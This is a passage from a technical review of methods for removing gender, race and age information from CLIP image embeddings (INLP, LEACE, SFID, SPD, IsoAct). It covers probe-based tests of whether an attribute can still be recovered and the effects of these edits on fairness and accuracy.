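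INLP has a useful refinement for cases where the attribute matters within a class. If women's embeddings are shifted by $+h$ among nurses and by $-h$ among surgeons, the shifts can cancel in the overall means, but a classifier trained only on nurses can still tell men from women. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train each round's classifier on one randomly chosen class, which requires class labels too. By the theorem, preventing linear prediction of the attribute within each of $C$ classes takes at most $C(k-1)$ directions. For two genders and the 52 occupations in FACET, that could be 52 of CLIP's 512 dimensions.

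### LEACE: the smallest sufficient edit

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) equalises the group means while changing the embeddings as little as possible. Let $\mu$ be the overall mean, $\Sigma$ the covariance of the embeddings, $\Sigma_{xz}$ their covariance with the group labels, and $M=(\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$, where $+$ marks a pseudoinverse. The edit is

$$r(x) = x - M^{+}\,Q\,M\,(x-\mu)$$

where $Q$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $M\Sigma_{xz}$. Multiplying by $M$ whitens the embeddings, so that they vary equally in all directions. $Q$ then picks out the part correlated with the attribute, and $M^{+}$ returns that part to the original scale for subtraction. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other affine edit that equalises the means has a smaller mean squared change, and that this holds for every way of measuring distance by an inner product.

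For two groups the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{w\cdot(x-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\;\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

LEACE combines INLP with the mean-difference projection. It uses the classifier's weights $w$ to estimate how much of the attribute an embedding contains, then moves the embedding along the difference of means $\delta$ by that amount. INLP uses $w$ for both steps, and the mean-difference projection uses $\delta$ for both.

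LEACE and the mean-difference projection remove the same information. Both discard exactly the component along $\delta$, so an affine map can recover either result from the other, and an unregularised linear probe does equally well on both. The LEACE output stays closer to the original embeddings, which is useful when it will be compared with unedited text embeddings. However, LEACE requires estimating a covariance matrix, which has 131,328 distinct entries in 512 dimensions. With only a few hundred images, $w$ would mostly fit noise.

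The guarantee covers only the images used for fitting. On new images, the true difference of means differs slightly from the estimated one, and the projection does not remove this discrepancy. Suppose both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance in $D$ dimensions, the attribute was easy to predict before the edit, and the fit used $n$ images per group. The groups then remain about $\sqrt{2D/n}$ standard deviations apart. If a probe was 95% accurate before the edit, a probe trained on plenty of new images would still reach about 69% accuracy with $n=1{,}000$, and 56% with $n=10{,}000$. This applies to both LEACE and the mean-difference projection.

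Nonlinear predictors are another matter, because groups with equal means can still differ in spread or shape. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network to predict the attribute and uses its gradient in place of fixed weights. If $f(x)$ is the network's log-odds for one group, each step is

$$x' = x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

which moves the embedding to where a local linear approximation of the network is undecided. For a linear $f$ without a bias term, this is the INLP step. Because the direction varies between images, the edit does not delete whole dimensions, but it also comes without a guarantee like that of LEACE.

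### Methods made for CLIP

Some methods edit single coordinates. CLIP-clip measures the mutual information between each coordinate and the attribute, meaning how much the coordinate reveals about the attribute, and drops the highest-ranked ones. In the comparison in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, it dropped 60. SFID, which Jung, Jang and Wang introduced in 2024, replaces coordinates instead:

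1. Train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict the attribute.
2. Select the coordinates that the forest relies on most, 100 of 512 by default.
3. Collect the images for which the forest's confidence is below 0.7, and average their values in the selected coordinates.
4. Put these averages in place of the selected coordinates in every image.

Both methods need attribute labels. Neither is likely to equalise the means, because each leaves $\delta$ unchanged in the coordinates it doesn't drop or replace. If $\delta$ were spread evenly, dropping 60 coordinates would leave 88% of its squared length, and replacing 100 would leave 80%. CLIP's loss gives little reason to expect $\delta$ to be concentrated in a few coordinates, because the loss depends only on dot products, so rotating the whole space would change every coordinate without changing the model's predictions.

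*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* tested whether the selected coordinates are specific to an attribute. On FairFace, the top 100 coordinates for gender shared 37 with those for race and 31 with those for age, while age and race shared about 20. Two random sets of 100 would also share about 20, though the paper calls the overlap severe entanglement. A more practical problem is that a selection made on one dataset fits another poorly. The top 100 coordinates for gender on FairFace and on FACET had only 40 in common.

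The paper's own method, subspace projection debiasing (SPD), runs INLP on labelled image embeddings, usually keeping five directions. With these as the rows of $B$ and $\bar{x}_{\text{low}}$ as the mean of the images that a random forest finds hard to classify, the edit is

$$x'' = (I-B^{\top}B)\,x + B^{\top}B\,\bar{x}_{\text{low}}$$

The second term is the same vector for every image, so it doesn't affect the accuracy of a linear probe with its own threshold. But it does affect zero-shot classification, where it adds $(B\bar{x}_{\text{low}})\cdot(Bt_c)$ to the score of class $c$. CLIP's image embeddings have a large common part, and if the projection removes some of it, the balance between classes shifts. Adding back a neutral mean approximately restores that balance, and it raised accuracy slightly in the paper's tests.

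### Rescaling can bring the attribute back

A projection shortens the embeddings, and most software for CLIP-style models rescales them to length one afterwards. This step is not linear, so it can undo the equality of the means. Let group A consist of copies of one embedding, and let half of group B have each of two others:

$$\text{A: } (0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6) \qquad \text{B: } (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)\ \text{ and }\ (0.8,\ -0.6,\ 0)$$

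All three vectors have length one, and the difference between the group means is $(0, 0, 0.6)$. Projecting out this difference sets the third coordinate to zero. Both groups then have the mean $(0.8, 0, 0)$, so no linear predictor of group membership does better than a constant guess under a convex loss.

Rescaling turns A's embedding into $(1, 0, 0)$ and leaves B's embeddings unchanged because they already have length one. The means are now 0.2 apart, and a threshold of 0.9 on the first coordinate separates the groups perfectly. This happens because the projection shortened A more than B, and rescaling turned that difference in length into a difference in the first coordinate.

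With one removed direction $v$, the remaining length is $\sqrt{1-(v\cdot x)^2}$, so the problem arises when the groups' scores along $v$ differ in absolute value. The effect is usually much smaller than in the example. If one group scores 0.10 and the other 0.05, and the images' common part has length 0.7, rescaling moves the means apart by about 0.003, compared with 0.05 before the projection. The concern grows with the number of removed directions. *Shielded Representations* notes that every projection step shortens the embedding, eventually to zero.

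One simple remedy is to leave the edited embeddings unscaled, which is harmless for zero-shot classification but changes search rankings. Another is to recompute the group means after rescaling and project out the difference that has reappeared, which removes another direction each time. A final rescaling can still leave some difference between the means.

### Moving along the sphere

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IsoAct*, edit the embeddings without leaving the sphere. Their method needs attribute labels and works as follows:

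1. Take the normalised mean of the training images as a reference point, and map the embeddings to the flat tangent space there.
2. Find directions along which the groups are far apart relative to the spread within each group. For two groups, this gives a single direction $u$ proportional to $(S+\rho I)^{-1}\delta$, where $\rho$ is a small constant.
3. Build a neutral embedding $n$ by averaging the images whose group a classifier predicts with less than 70% confidence, and scaling the average to length one.
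4. Rotate each embedding until its component along $u$ equals that of $n$.

At full strength, which Park and colleagues selected for all three FairFace attributes on CLIP, the last step is

$$x^{+} = p\,u + \sqrt{1-p^2}\;\frac{x-(u\cdot x)\,u}{\lVert x-(u\cdot x)\,u\rVert}, \qquad p = n\cdot u$$

The result always has length one, but this does not solve the rescaling problem. The fraction in this formula is the embedding after an ordinary projection and rescaling. IsoAct multiplies it by a constant and adds a constant vector, neither of which affects what a linear probe can learn. In the three-coordinate example, with $u$ along the third coordinate, the groups would remain perfectly separable.

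Also, $u$ is close to a classifier's weight vector when $\rho$ is small and approaches the difference of means only when $\rho$ is large. Either fact may help explain why a probe could still predict gender well above chance from the edited CLIP embeddings. For more than two groups, IsoAct processes the directions one at a time, and each rotation slightly changes the components already set. For race, Park and colleagues went through six directions twice.

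In the comparison, departures from unit length count against the other methods. The lengths of SPD's outputs differed from 1 by 0.01 to 0.05 on average, and those of SFID's by less than 0.01. Computing a cosine includes dividing by the length, so these errors matter mainly for software that assumes unit vectors and skips the division. A related approach, WRING, also replaces projection with rotation.

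### Choosing a method

| Method | Labels on images | Equal means on the fitted data, before rescaling | Keeps unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboShot | None | Not guaranteed | No |
| Mean difference | Attribute | Yes | No |
| INLP | Attribute; also class for the refinement | Approximately, after enough rounds | No |
| LEACE | Attribute | Yes | No |
| CLIP-clip, SFID | Attribute | Not guaranteed | No |
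| SPD | Attribute | Approximately, with enough directions | No |
| IsoAct | Attribute | Not guaranteed | Yes |

Without labelled images, text directions are the only option, and RoboShot is worth trying if nobody knows in advance what misleads the classifier. With a few hundred labelled images per group, the estimated difference of means is noisy, so it makes sense to compare it with the text direction before relying on either. With several thousand, LEACE is the best default, though the simpler mean-difference projection is just as good if the embeddings will only be used to train new linear classifiers. Making the attribute unreadable within each class also requires class labels, and the group means must match in every class.

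An attribute with more groups takes more directions to remove and leaves fewer images for estimating each group's mean. *IndicFairFace* (Mohsin, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used INLP to remove the differences between India's 36 states and territories from CLIP, SigLIP 2 and other models, with 100 training faces for each state or territory. Equalising 36 means requires removing at most 35 directions, which is acceptable in a 512-dimensional space, but 100 faces are too few to estimate each mean well. Merging neighbouring states into larger regions would give more reliable directions but ignore differences within each region.

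If later software requires unit-length embeddings, LEACE followed by rescaling is a reasonable choice, provided one checks the group means again afterwards. Mohsin and colleagues instead interpolate along the sphere between the original and the projected embedding. This lets them adjust the strength of the edit, but any setting below full strength keeps part of the attribute by design.

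## Testing whether the attribute can still be recovered

A method for removing an attribute has fully worked only if nobody can predict the attribute from the edited embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues define success relative to a class of classifiers. For example, embeddings are guarded against linear classifiers if no linear classifier predicts the attribute better than always guessing the most common group. The definition covers every classifier in the class, but researchers can test only a few. A probe that succeeds on new images therefore shows that the attribute is recoverable, but when a probe fails, a better one might still succeed.

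### Why the removed direction is the wrong test

Projecting out a direction $v$ makes every image score zero along $v$. This would also happen with a random direction, so the zero scores are not evidence that the attribute is gone.

Suppose that $v$ comes from text and has a cosine of 0.6 with $\delta$, the true difference between the two groups' mean image embeddings. Let $\delta$ have length 4, and let the embeddings in each group vary normally around their mean, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The projection removes a component of length 2.4 and leaves

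$$\lVert \delta - (v\cdot\delta)\,v\rVert = 4\sqrt{1-0.6^2} = 3.2$$

which is 80% of the original separation. With equally common groups, the best linear classifier was right $\Phi(4/2)$ = 97.7% of the time before the edit, and is still right $\Phi(3.2/2)$ = 94.5% of the time afterwards. A classifier that uses only the score along $v$ falls from 88.5% to 50%, so anyone who tested that score alone would think the removal was complete.

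| Cosine between $v$ and $\delta$ | Separation left | Best linear accuracy after projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80% | 94.5% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 88.5% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 80.8% |
| 0.95 | 31% | 73.4% |
| 0.99 | 14% | 61.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |

Even a cosine of 0.95, which would be very good for a text direction, leaves the attribute easy to predict. In real embeddings the noise also differs between directions. If both groups have the covariance $S$, the best linear accuracy after projecting out $v$ is $\Phi(\Delta/2)$, where

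$$\Delta^2 = \delta^{\top}S^{-1}\delta - \frac{(v^{\top}S^{-1}\delta)^2}{v^{\top}S^{-1}v}$$

This is zero only if $v$ is parallel to $\delta$. Otherwise, the result depends on both the noise and the cosine, so one has to measure it with a probe.

Ravfogel and colleagues found the same problem in real word embeddings. They labelled words as male-biased or female-biased by their scores along the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she". They then removed ten hand-picked directions, including that difference. This removed the score that had defined the labels, but a new linear classifier still identified a word's group 80.7% of the time. Removing ten directions that INLP had learned from the labels lowered the figure to 54.4%.

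Partial removal is even easier to undo. If an edit shrinks the component along $v$ to 38% of its size, as Lian and colleagues' formula roughly does, a linear probe can compensate with a larger weight along $v$. Without regularisation, the probe's accuracy hardly changes. Such an edit can make search results less skewed, but someone who trains a new classifier can still recover the attribute.

### A test protocol

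1. Divide the labelled images into three sets, with no person in more than one. Use the first to fit the edit, the second to train probes and the third to score them.
2. Edit all the images exactly as the final system will, including any rescaling to length one.
3. Train a new linear probe on the second set, choose its regularisation by cross-validation within that set, and score it on the third.
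4. Do the same with the unedited embeddings and with shuffled labels, and work out the accuracy of always guessing the most common group.
5. Repeat the test on a second dataset, keeping the edit fitted on the first.
6. Repeat everything with nonlinear probes.

The probe must be new because an edit can make one classifier fail without removing the information it used. Ravfogel and colleagues cite earlier work on adversarial training, in which a network learns to hide an attribute from a classifier trained alongside it. Even when the attribute seemed hidden, other classifiers of the same design could often still extract it.

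The probe needs training images that were not used to fit the edit. By the LEACE theorem, if an edit gives the groups equal means on some set of images, a logistic regression trained on those same images learns nothing about the attribute and scores at chance on any test set, even if the groups' true means still differ. Someone with new labelled images could find the remaining difference.

Keeping all of a person's images in either the training set or the test set prevents a probe from recognising people instead of the attribute. CelebA has about 200,000 images of 10,000 people, so a random split would put most people in both sets. A nearest-neighbour probe could then find another picture of the same person and copy its label. Modified copies of an image cause the same problem, so they should stay in the same set as the original. Mohsin and colleagues, for instance, filled gaps in their dataset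 with flipped, rotated and cropped copies of faces.

Training a probe on shuffled labels shows what score to expect by chance, given the number of images and the mix of groups. If the labels are shuffled between people, so that all pictures of one person share a label, the probe can score above chance only by luck or because the same people are in the training and test sets. If a probe can't predict the attribute well even from the unedited embeddings, its failure on the edited ones is little evidence that the edit removed the attribute.

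The second dataset tests whether the edit removed the attribute in general or only one dataset's version of it. The difference of means may point in a different direction in everyday photographs than in portraits. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.8, an edit that works perfectly on the portraits leaves 60% of the separation in the photographs (see the table above).

A claim that the attribute is gone should also include a margin of error. With 1,500 test images, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 1.3 percentage points, so a score of 52% is compatible with either chance or a small remaining signal. A probe that fails on the whole dataset may still succeed on images of nurses alone, so anyone concerned with fairness within a profession should also test each profession separately.

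### Linear probes on edited CLIP embeddings

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, which introduced SPD, reports the most detailed results. The paper edits CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings of FairFace portraits with either SFID, which replaces 100 of the 512 coordinates, or SPD, which projects out directions found by INLP. The table shows how accurately new logistic regression probes, trained after each edit, predicted the attribute the edit was supposed to remove.

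| Attribute | Unedited | SFID | SPD, 1 direction | SPD, 5 directions | SPD, 10 directions | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 94.7% | 94.0% | 92.9% | 67.7% | 59.3% | 50% |
| Race | 71.4% | 70.9% | 71.5% | 27.5% | 19.1% | 14.3% |
| Age | 60.2% | 59.6% | 60.2% | 30.0% | 29.6% | 11.1% |

SFID left race, age and gender almost as easy to predict as before. SPD with one direction did no better for race and age and only slightly better for gender, but SPD with five directions removed most of the signal.

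The paper compares these figures with a uniform guess, which is too low a baseline for race and age. About 30% of the people in FairFace are in their twenties, and about 19% are labeled "White". Always guessing the most common group would score about as well as the probe did for age after five directions were removed and for race after ten. By this measure, the removal was more complete than the paper's baseline suggests. Accuracy can miss a weak signal, though, because a probe may assign better probabilities without changing its top guess. A probe trained with equal weight on each group would be more sensitive. Men make up about 53% of the images, so the probe's 59.3% accuracy for gender is still above the baseline.

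The paper concludes from the results for one direction that attribute information is spread over several directions. This is expected for race and age, which have more than two groups. For gender, the conclusion conflicts with the LEACE theorem, which implies that removing the difference of means alone would have stopped a linear classifier from recovering gender on the fitted images. The 92.9% figure applies only to the direction that INLP happens to pick first.

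Under the normal model, an accuracy of 94.7% corresponds to groups 3.2 standard deviations apart, and 92.9% to groups 2.9 apart. Removing the first direction therefore reduced the separation by only about 9%, roughly as much as removing a text direction with a cosine of 0.42 would in the simple example. Removing five directions left 28% of the separation, and removing ten left 15%.

| Edit, gender | Probe accuracy | Separation left under the normal model |
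|---|---|---|
| SFID | 94.0% | 97% |
| SPD, 1 direction | 92.9% | 91% |
| SPD, 5 directions | 67.7% | 28% |
| SPD, 10 directions | 59.3% | 15% |

This explanation can be tested by fitting the difference of means on FairFace's 86,744 training images and projecting it out. With that many images, the estimation error would be small, so under the normal model a probe trained on plenty of new images should reach only about 53% accuracy. Projecting out this single direction would then remove the attribute better than projecting out ten from INLP. The paper doesn't include this comparison, which would take only a few minutes on stored embeddings.

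### An independent comparison

Park and colleagues also ran both methods, along with their own, IsoAct, which rotates embeddings on the sphere. They too used FairFace and CLIP ViT-B/32, but with 3,500 training images and 1,500 test images per attribute. They trained a new probe after every edit, giving each group equal weight.

| Attribute | Unedited | SFID | SPD | IsoAct | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
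| Gender | 77.2% | 76.1% | 54.8% | 65.7% | 50.1% |
| Race | 39.7% | 39.9% | 16.1% | 20.3% | 14.6% |
| Age | 29.9% | 29.7% | 18.6% | 13.2% | 14.8% |

They summarise recoverability with a score that is 0 for the unedited embeddings and 1 for shuffled labels. If $M$, $O$ and $N$ are the results for the edited embeddings, the unedited embeddings and the shuffled labels, the score is the average of

$$1 - \frac{|M-N|}{|O-N|}$$

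over accuracy and macro F1. SPD scored 0.82 for gender, 0.97 for race and 0.75 for age, compared with 0.43, 0.80 and 0.92 for IsoAct. SFID scored between −0.01 and 0.04.

These results support the earlier finding that SFID leaves the attribute recoverable and SPD removes most of it. They are fairly convincing on this point because Park and colleagues were promoting a rival method, yet SPD beat it for gender and race. Given the size of the test set, accuracy is within two standard errors of chance for race after SPD and for age after IsoAct. Both methods left a clear signal for gender.

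The raw accuracies are not comparable with those in the SPD paper. The probe for gender reached only 77.2% on unedited embeddings, compared with 94.7% in the SPD paper with the same type of encoder. The smaller training set is unlikely to be the main reason, since under the normal model it should lower accuracy by only about two points. The images or their preparation may have differed. A probe that misses much of the signal before the edit may also miss much of what remains afterwards.

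Park and colleagues also used the same 3,500 images to fit the edits and to train the probes. If an edit had made the two genders' means exactly equal on those images, the probe would have scored at chance, but under the normal model someone with many new images could still have reached about 64% accuracy. The low figures in the table may therefore understate how well others could recover gender.

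They simplified the shuffled baseline by comparing the unedited probe's predictions with shuffled labels instead of training new probes on those labels. This gives a reasonable estimate of chance but would not reveal whether any people are in both sets. They also chose each method's settings by the sum of search quality and the reduction in recoverability, so the table doesn't show the most each method could remove.

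An edit can badly damage the embeddings and still leave the attribute recoverable. Park and colleagues also tested an adapted version of CMF, which trains a new encoder and decoder. After this edit, searching for photographs by caption put the right image first less than 1% of the time, down from 59%, but a probe could still predict gender with 65.1% accuracy.

### When nobody probes the final embeddings

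Mohsin and colleagues measured bias between Indian states but didn't test whether a new probe could recover the state from the finished embeddings. Their INLP procedure stops when its own classifier falls to about 50% accuracy. Chance accuracy across 36 states and territories would be under 3%, so that threshold must refer to a two-way task. The supplement describes one that separates "An Indian person" from phrases such as "A Chinese person" and "A Pakistani person". Even if a classifier can no longer separate those groups, another may still be able to separate the states.

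Two later steps can also keep or restore information about the attribute. One is the partial interpolation back towards the original embedding, mentioned earlier. The other adds a multiple of the prompt's embedding to make up for lost similarity to the prompt. If that multiple is calculated separately for each image, it depends on how much the projection removed from the image, so adding it restores some of the removed information.

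The paper's main measures are how much the average similarity to a prompt such as "An Indian person" varies between states, and how evenly the states appear among the top 500 search results. Both use scores along one text direction, so they are relevant to that search but can't show whether the state can still be recovered. The figures also contain errors, since the paper lists reductions of up to 437% in the second measure, which can't fall by more than 100%.

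### Nonlinear recovery

The objection that debiasing may hide an attribute without removing it comes from research on word embeddings. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods that substantially reduced gender bias by their own definition of bias. They found that the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected the bias and could be used to recover it. Words that no longer scored on the gender direction kept many of their neighbours.

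Ravfogel and colleagues developed INLP partly in response and ran similar tests on it. They took the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased words and 7,500 neutral words from GloVe, a set of embeddings learned from which words occur together. They then applied 35 rounds of INLP.

| Test | Before | After 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, accuracy | 100% | 49.3% |
| Overlap between two automatic clusters and the genders | 100% | 0.3% |
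| Small neural network, accuracy | – | 85.0% |
| Correlation of professions' original bias with that of their neighbours | 0.85 | 0.73 |

After INLP, a linear classifier could no longer do better than guessing, which is what the method was designed to achieve. But a neural network with one hidden layer still predicted the attribute correctly 85% of the time. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, was only at chance on the same embeddings. Anyone who tried only the support vector machine would have concluded that the attribute was gone. It is therefore best to try several kinds of nonlinear probe and report the one that does best on held-out data.

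The result for neighbours is harder to interpret. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" may keep male-biased neighbours simply because it is close to other scientific professions, many of which were originally male-biased. A neural network could use the same topics to predict gender, so some of what it recovered may be subject matter that correlates with gender, and one might not want to remove that.

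The 85% from the word experiment is also hard to apply to CLIP because the labels differ. The word labels came from the embeddings themselves and covered only the most biased words, so the two groups were perfectly separable at the start. FairFace's labels come from people looking at photographs and cover everyone in the dataset.

Nonlinear probes can still be expected to recover some information about the attribute, because groups with equal means can differ in variance. Suppose that after an edit the two groups have the same mean, and all the variation is normal and independent across 500 perpendicular directions. In the first 250 directions, group A has a variance of 1.1 and group B has 0.9. In the other 250, these variances are swapped. A linear probe can reach only about 51% accuracy, because it uses a single direction and the groups are distributed almost identically along any one direction.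 A quadratic probe can use $\lVert x_1\rVert^2 - \lVert x_2\rVert^2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the deviations from the mean in the two sets of directions. This difference averages 50 for group A and −50 for group B, with a standard deviation of about 32 in both, so the probe is right 94% of the time.

CLIP embeddings vary mostly along far fewer directions than this, and their coordinates are correlated, so the effect would be weaker. But the example shows how small differences in spread can add up over hundreds of dimensions, and no method that only equalises means will remove them.

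### Evidence from chest X-rays

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, compared linear and nonlinear probes for sex, race and age on six medical CLIP-style models. The probes were a linear classifier, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a neural network with one hidden layer. The study kept all of a patient's images in the same data split. It did not remove any attribute, so the results show only how the models encode these attributes before any removal. The table gives the AUROC, where guessing would score 0.5.

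| Model | Race, linear | Race, nearest neighbours | Race, neural network | Sex, linear | Sex, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| BioViL | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| BioViL-T | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| CheXzero | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

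For BioViL and BioViL-T, the linear probe predicted race at close to or below chance, while the neural network scored 0.70 and 0.67. Someone using only the linear probe would have concluded that these embeddings contain no information about race. Nearest neighbours would have led to much the same conclusion for five of the six models, which is another reason to try more than one nonlinear probe.

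Part of the difference may come from poorly fitted linear probes. MedCLIP's linear probe scored 0.59 for sex, below the nearest-neighbour classifier's 0.71, and its score of 0.45 for race is worse than guessing. Sourget and colleagues tuned only the linear probe's learning rate, and a logistic regression trained to convergence might have recovered more information. The gap between the linear and nonlinear probes is therefore an uncertain measure of how much information only nonlinear probes can recover.

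They also plotted the embeddings along their two leading principal components and saw no clear pattern for any of the three attributes. The probes could still recover the attributes, so overlap between men and women in such a plot does not show that gender is unrecoverable. The differences between the groups' means were spread over many coordinates, which is consistent with SFID's failure to remove attributes by replacing a limited number of coordinates.

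### What remains untested for CLIP

A published test of a nonlinear probe on projected CLIP embeddings is hard to find, although one may exist. The SPD paper and Park and colleagues report only linear probes, and Park and colleagues warn that nonlinear predictors may still be able to recover the attribute. A simple experiment would be to project the difference of means out of FairFace embeddings, train a small neural network on new images, and compare it with the same network trained on unedited embeddings and on shuffled labels. Given the results for word embeddings and X-rays, gender would probably still be recoverable to some extent.

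The appropriate test depends on who will use the embeddings. If the person editing them will use them only in their own linear classifier, a linear probe tests the relevant risk. If others will receive the embeddings and can train any model on them, the nonlinear result is the relevant one, and an edit that only equalises means should not be described as making the attribute private. Sourget and colleagues caution that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that a particular disease classifier uses it.

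## Effects on predictions, accuracy and other attributes

A probe measures what someone could learn from an embedding, but the people in the photographs are more likely to care whether a classifier mislabels them or a search engine leaves them out because of their gender or race. Removing an attribute affects these outcomes differently than it affects the probe, and can also unintentionally change how the system treats other attributes.

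### Measuring outcomes

For a classifier, a common measure is the demographic parity gap. With two groups, $a=0$ and $a=1$, and a set $C$ of classes, it is

$$\Delta\text{DP} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\left|\Pr(\hat y=c\mid a=1)-\Pr(\hat y=c\mid a=0)\right|$$

If a model labels 12% of men and 4% of women as guards, that class contributes 8 points to the gap. Even a perfect classifier has a gap if a larger share of the men than of the women in the test images are guards. Another measure compares how often the model recognises actual guards in each group, and a perfect classifier scores zero on it.

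For image search, one takes queries that don't mention the attribute and compares each group's share of the top results, $\hat p_a$, with its share of the collection, $p_a$. Skew@100 uses the top 100 images and averages

$$\max_a\left|\ln\frac{\hat p_a}{p_a}\right|$$

over the queries. MaxSkew leaves out the absolute value, so it counts only over-representation.

Measured effects on predictions, accuracy and other attributes depend on the class names, queries and images used, while how well a concept can be recovered depends on the embeddings and the probe, regardless of the task.

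### What SPD changed

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* tested CLIP ViT-B/32 on classification and search after SPD had removed five gender directions. The classification task covered 52 occupations in FACET, and the search task used Flickr30K captions without gendered words.

| Edit | Parity gap | Accuracy | Skew@100 | Right image first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.60 ± 0.93 | 52.17% | 0.172 ± 0.099 | 58.9% |
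| SFID | 10.15 ± 0.85 | 52.14% | 0.074 ± 0.062 | 58.5% |
| SPD | 9.94 ± 0.76 | 51.29% | 0.070 ± 0.057 | 59.7% |

SPD removed only about a seventh of the parity gap and lowered accuracy by a little under a point. If the errors were independent, the reduction in the gap would be about 1.4 standard errors. Both rows use the same photographs, so a paired comparison would probably be more precise, but the paper doesn't include one.

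If the figures are percentage points, the gap can't follow the paper's formula above. Each group's predictions add up to 100%, so the differences add up to at most 200 points, and their average over 52 classes is at most 3.8. The paper also describes bias as unequal accuracy between groups within a class, and the average difference in that accuracy could easily be 11.60.

Skew fell by more than half. If men and women were equally common in the collection, a skew of 0.172 would mean a split of about 58 to 42 in the results, and 0.070 a split of about 53 to 47. Even drawing 100 images at random from 1,000 evenly split ones would give an average skew of about 0.08, so SPD and SFID are both at the level of chance, and the small difference between them isn't meaningful.

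With a ResNet-50 encoder, removing five directions lowered skew from 0.188 to 0.118, and removing ten lowered it only to 0.117. The share of searches that ranked the right image first was 57.0% with five directions removed and 55.3% with ten.

### Even outcomes with a readable attribute

SFID reduced skew almost as much as SPD, although a new probe could still identify gender 94% of the time after SFID and only 68% after SPD. The comparison is not exact because the probes used FairFace portraits and the searches used Flickr30K, but the difference is large.

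A search query or class prompt scores images along one direction. If that direction is perpendicular to the difference between the average embeddings of images of men and women, the two groups get equal average scores, even if a probe can predict gender perfectly from other directions. Editing only the prompts can therefore even out search results without changing how well any probe predicts gender from the image embeddings.

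### Unequal outcomes with a hidden attribute

A classifier can also be less accurate for one gender when a linear probe cannot detect gender in the embeddings, because gender differences within occupations can cancel in the overall means, as in the earlier example of nurses and surgeons. If female doctors in the photographs wear scrubs more often than male doctors do, a classifier that recognises doctors by their white coats will miss a larger share of the women.

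Even without such differences in clothing, groups with equal means can still get different decisions. In the earlier example where both groups had an average score of zero, a classifier that accepts scores above 0.5 accepts 75% of group B and nobody in group A. The guarantee in *LEACE* doesn't rule this out because it covers convex losses, not decisions made with a threshold.

The problem can be worse with more than two classes. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. Group A is at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and group B is at $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, with equal numbers at each point. Both groups have the mean $(0,0)$, so a logistic regression learns nothing about the group. But a classifier with one class per quadrant assigns each class to members of only one group, so its predictions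 determine the group exactly. Its parity gap is 0.5, the highest possible with four classes.

A classifier with more than two classes can leak an attribute through its predictions even when the groups have equal mean embeddings. Each class score is linear, but choosing the highest score is not a linear operation. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a classifier that leaks the attribute this way exists whenever flat boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one group. They also prove that a two-class classifier can't leak the attribute, provided that no linear classifier with a hard threshold can predict it from the embeddings, which is a stronger condition than equal means. The two-class result doesn't cover a zero-shot classifier with 52 occupations.

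### Damage to other attributes

The SPD paper also trained probes for the attributes that it had not tried to remove. The table gives their accuracy on FairFace.

| Directions removed | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 94.7% | 60.2% |
| 5 for race | – | 94.7% | 59.9% |
| 10 for race | – | 68.3% | 47.5% |
| 5 for gender | 71.5% | – | 60.1% |
| 10 for gender | 71.5% | – | 59.8% |
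| 5 for age | 69.6% | 94.0% | – |
| 10 for age | 30.8% | 55.5% | – |

Removing five directions did little harm, but removing ten race or age directions destroyed much of the information about the other attributes. Removing ten age directions hid gender even better than removing ten gender directions (55.5% compared with 59.3%).

The paper concludes that the later directions are more entangled with other attributes. Only the edits for race and age caused damage, possibly also because they removed more dimensions. The procedure fits one weight vector per group in each round, so a round can remove several dimensions for race or age but only one for gender. If "ten" directions means ten rounds, the edits removed up to 70 dimensions for race and up to 90 for age.

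Some loss is unavoidable when the attributes are correlated in the data. Let $a$ be the removed attribute, $b$ another attribute, and $s$ any linear score on the edited embeddings. If the groups of $a$ have equal means, $s$ is uncorrelated with $a$, and therefore

$$\text{corr}(s,b)^2 \le 1-\text{corr}(a,b)^2$$

because $s$ can't capture the part of $b$ that $a$ predicts. Take the earlier example in which 60% of women and 20% of men are nurses. With equally many women and men, the correlation is 0.41, so no linear score can explain more than 83% of the variance in who is a nurse. If all the women and none of the men were nurses, removing gender would also make nurses linearly undetectable.

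It should be possible to remove race information without harming gender information, unless the share of men in FairFace differs greatly between races. Six directions are enough for seven race groups, so fitting six would be better than taking ten from INLP.

### Can projection amplify a bias nobody measured?

Probes can only test for attributes that someone has labelled. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *WRING Out the Bias*, argue that projection tends to amplify biases in the attributes left out. They define the bias of a query $v$ between two groups as the difference between its cosines with the group directions $d_1$ and $d_2$. Let $P_C$ project onto the span of the directions for the attribute to be removed. If $v$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ have length one, the bias after removal is

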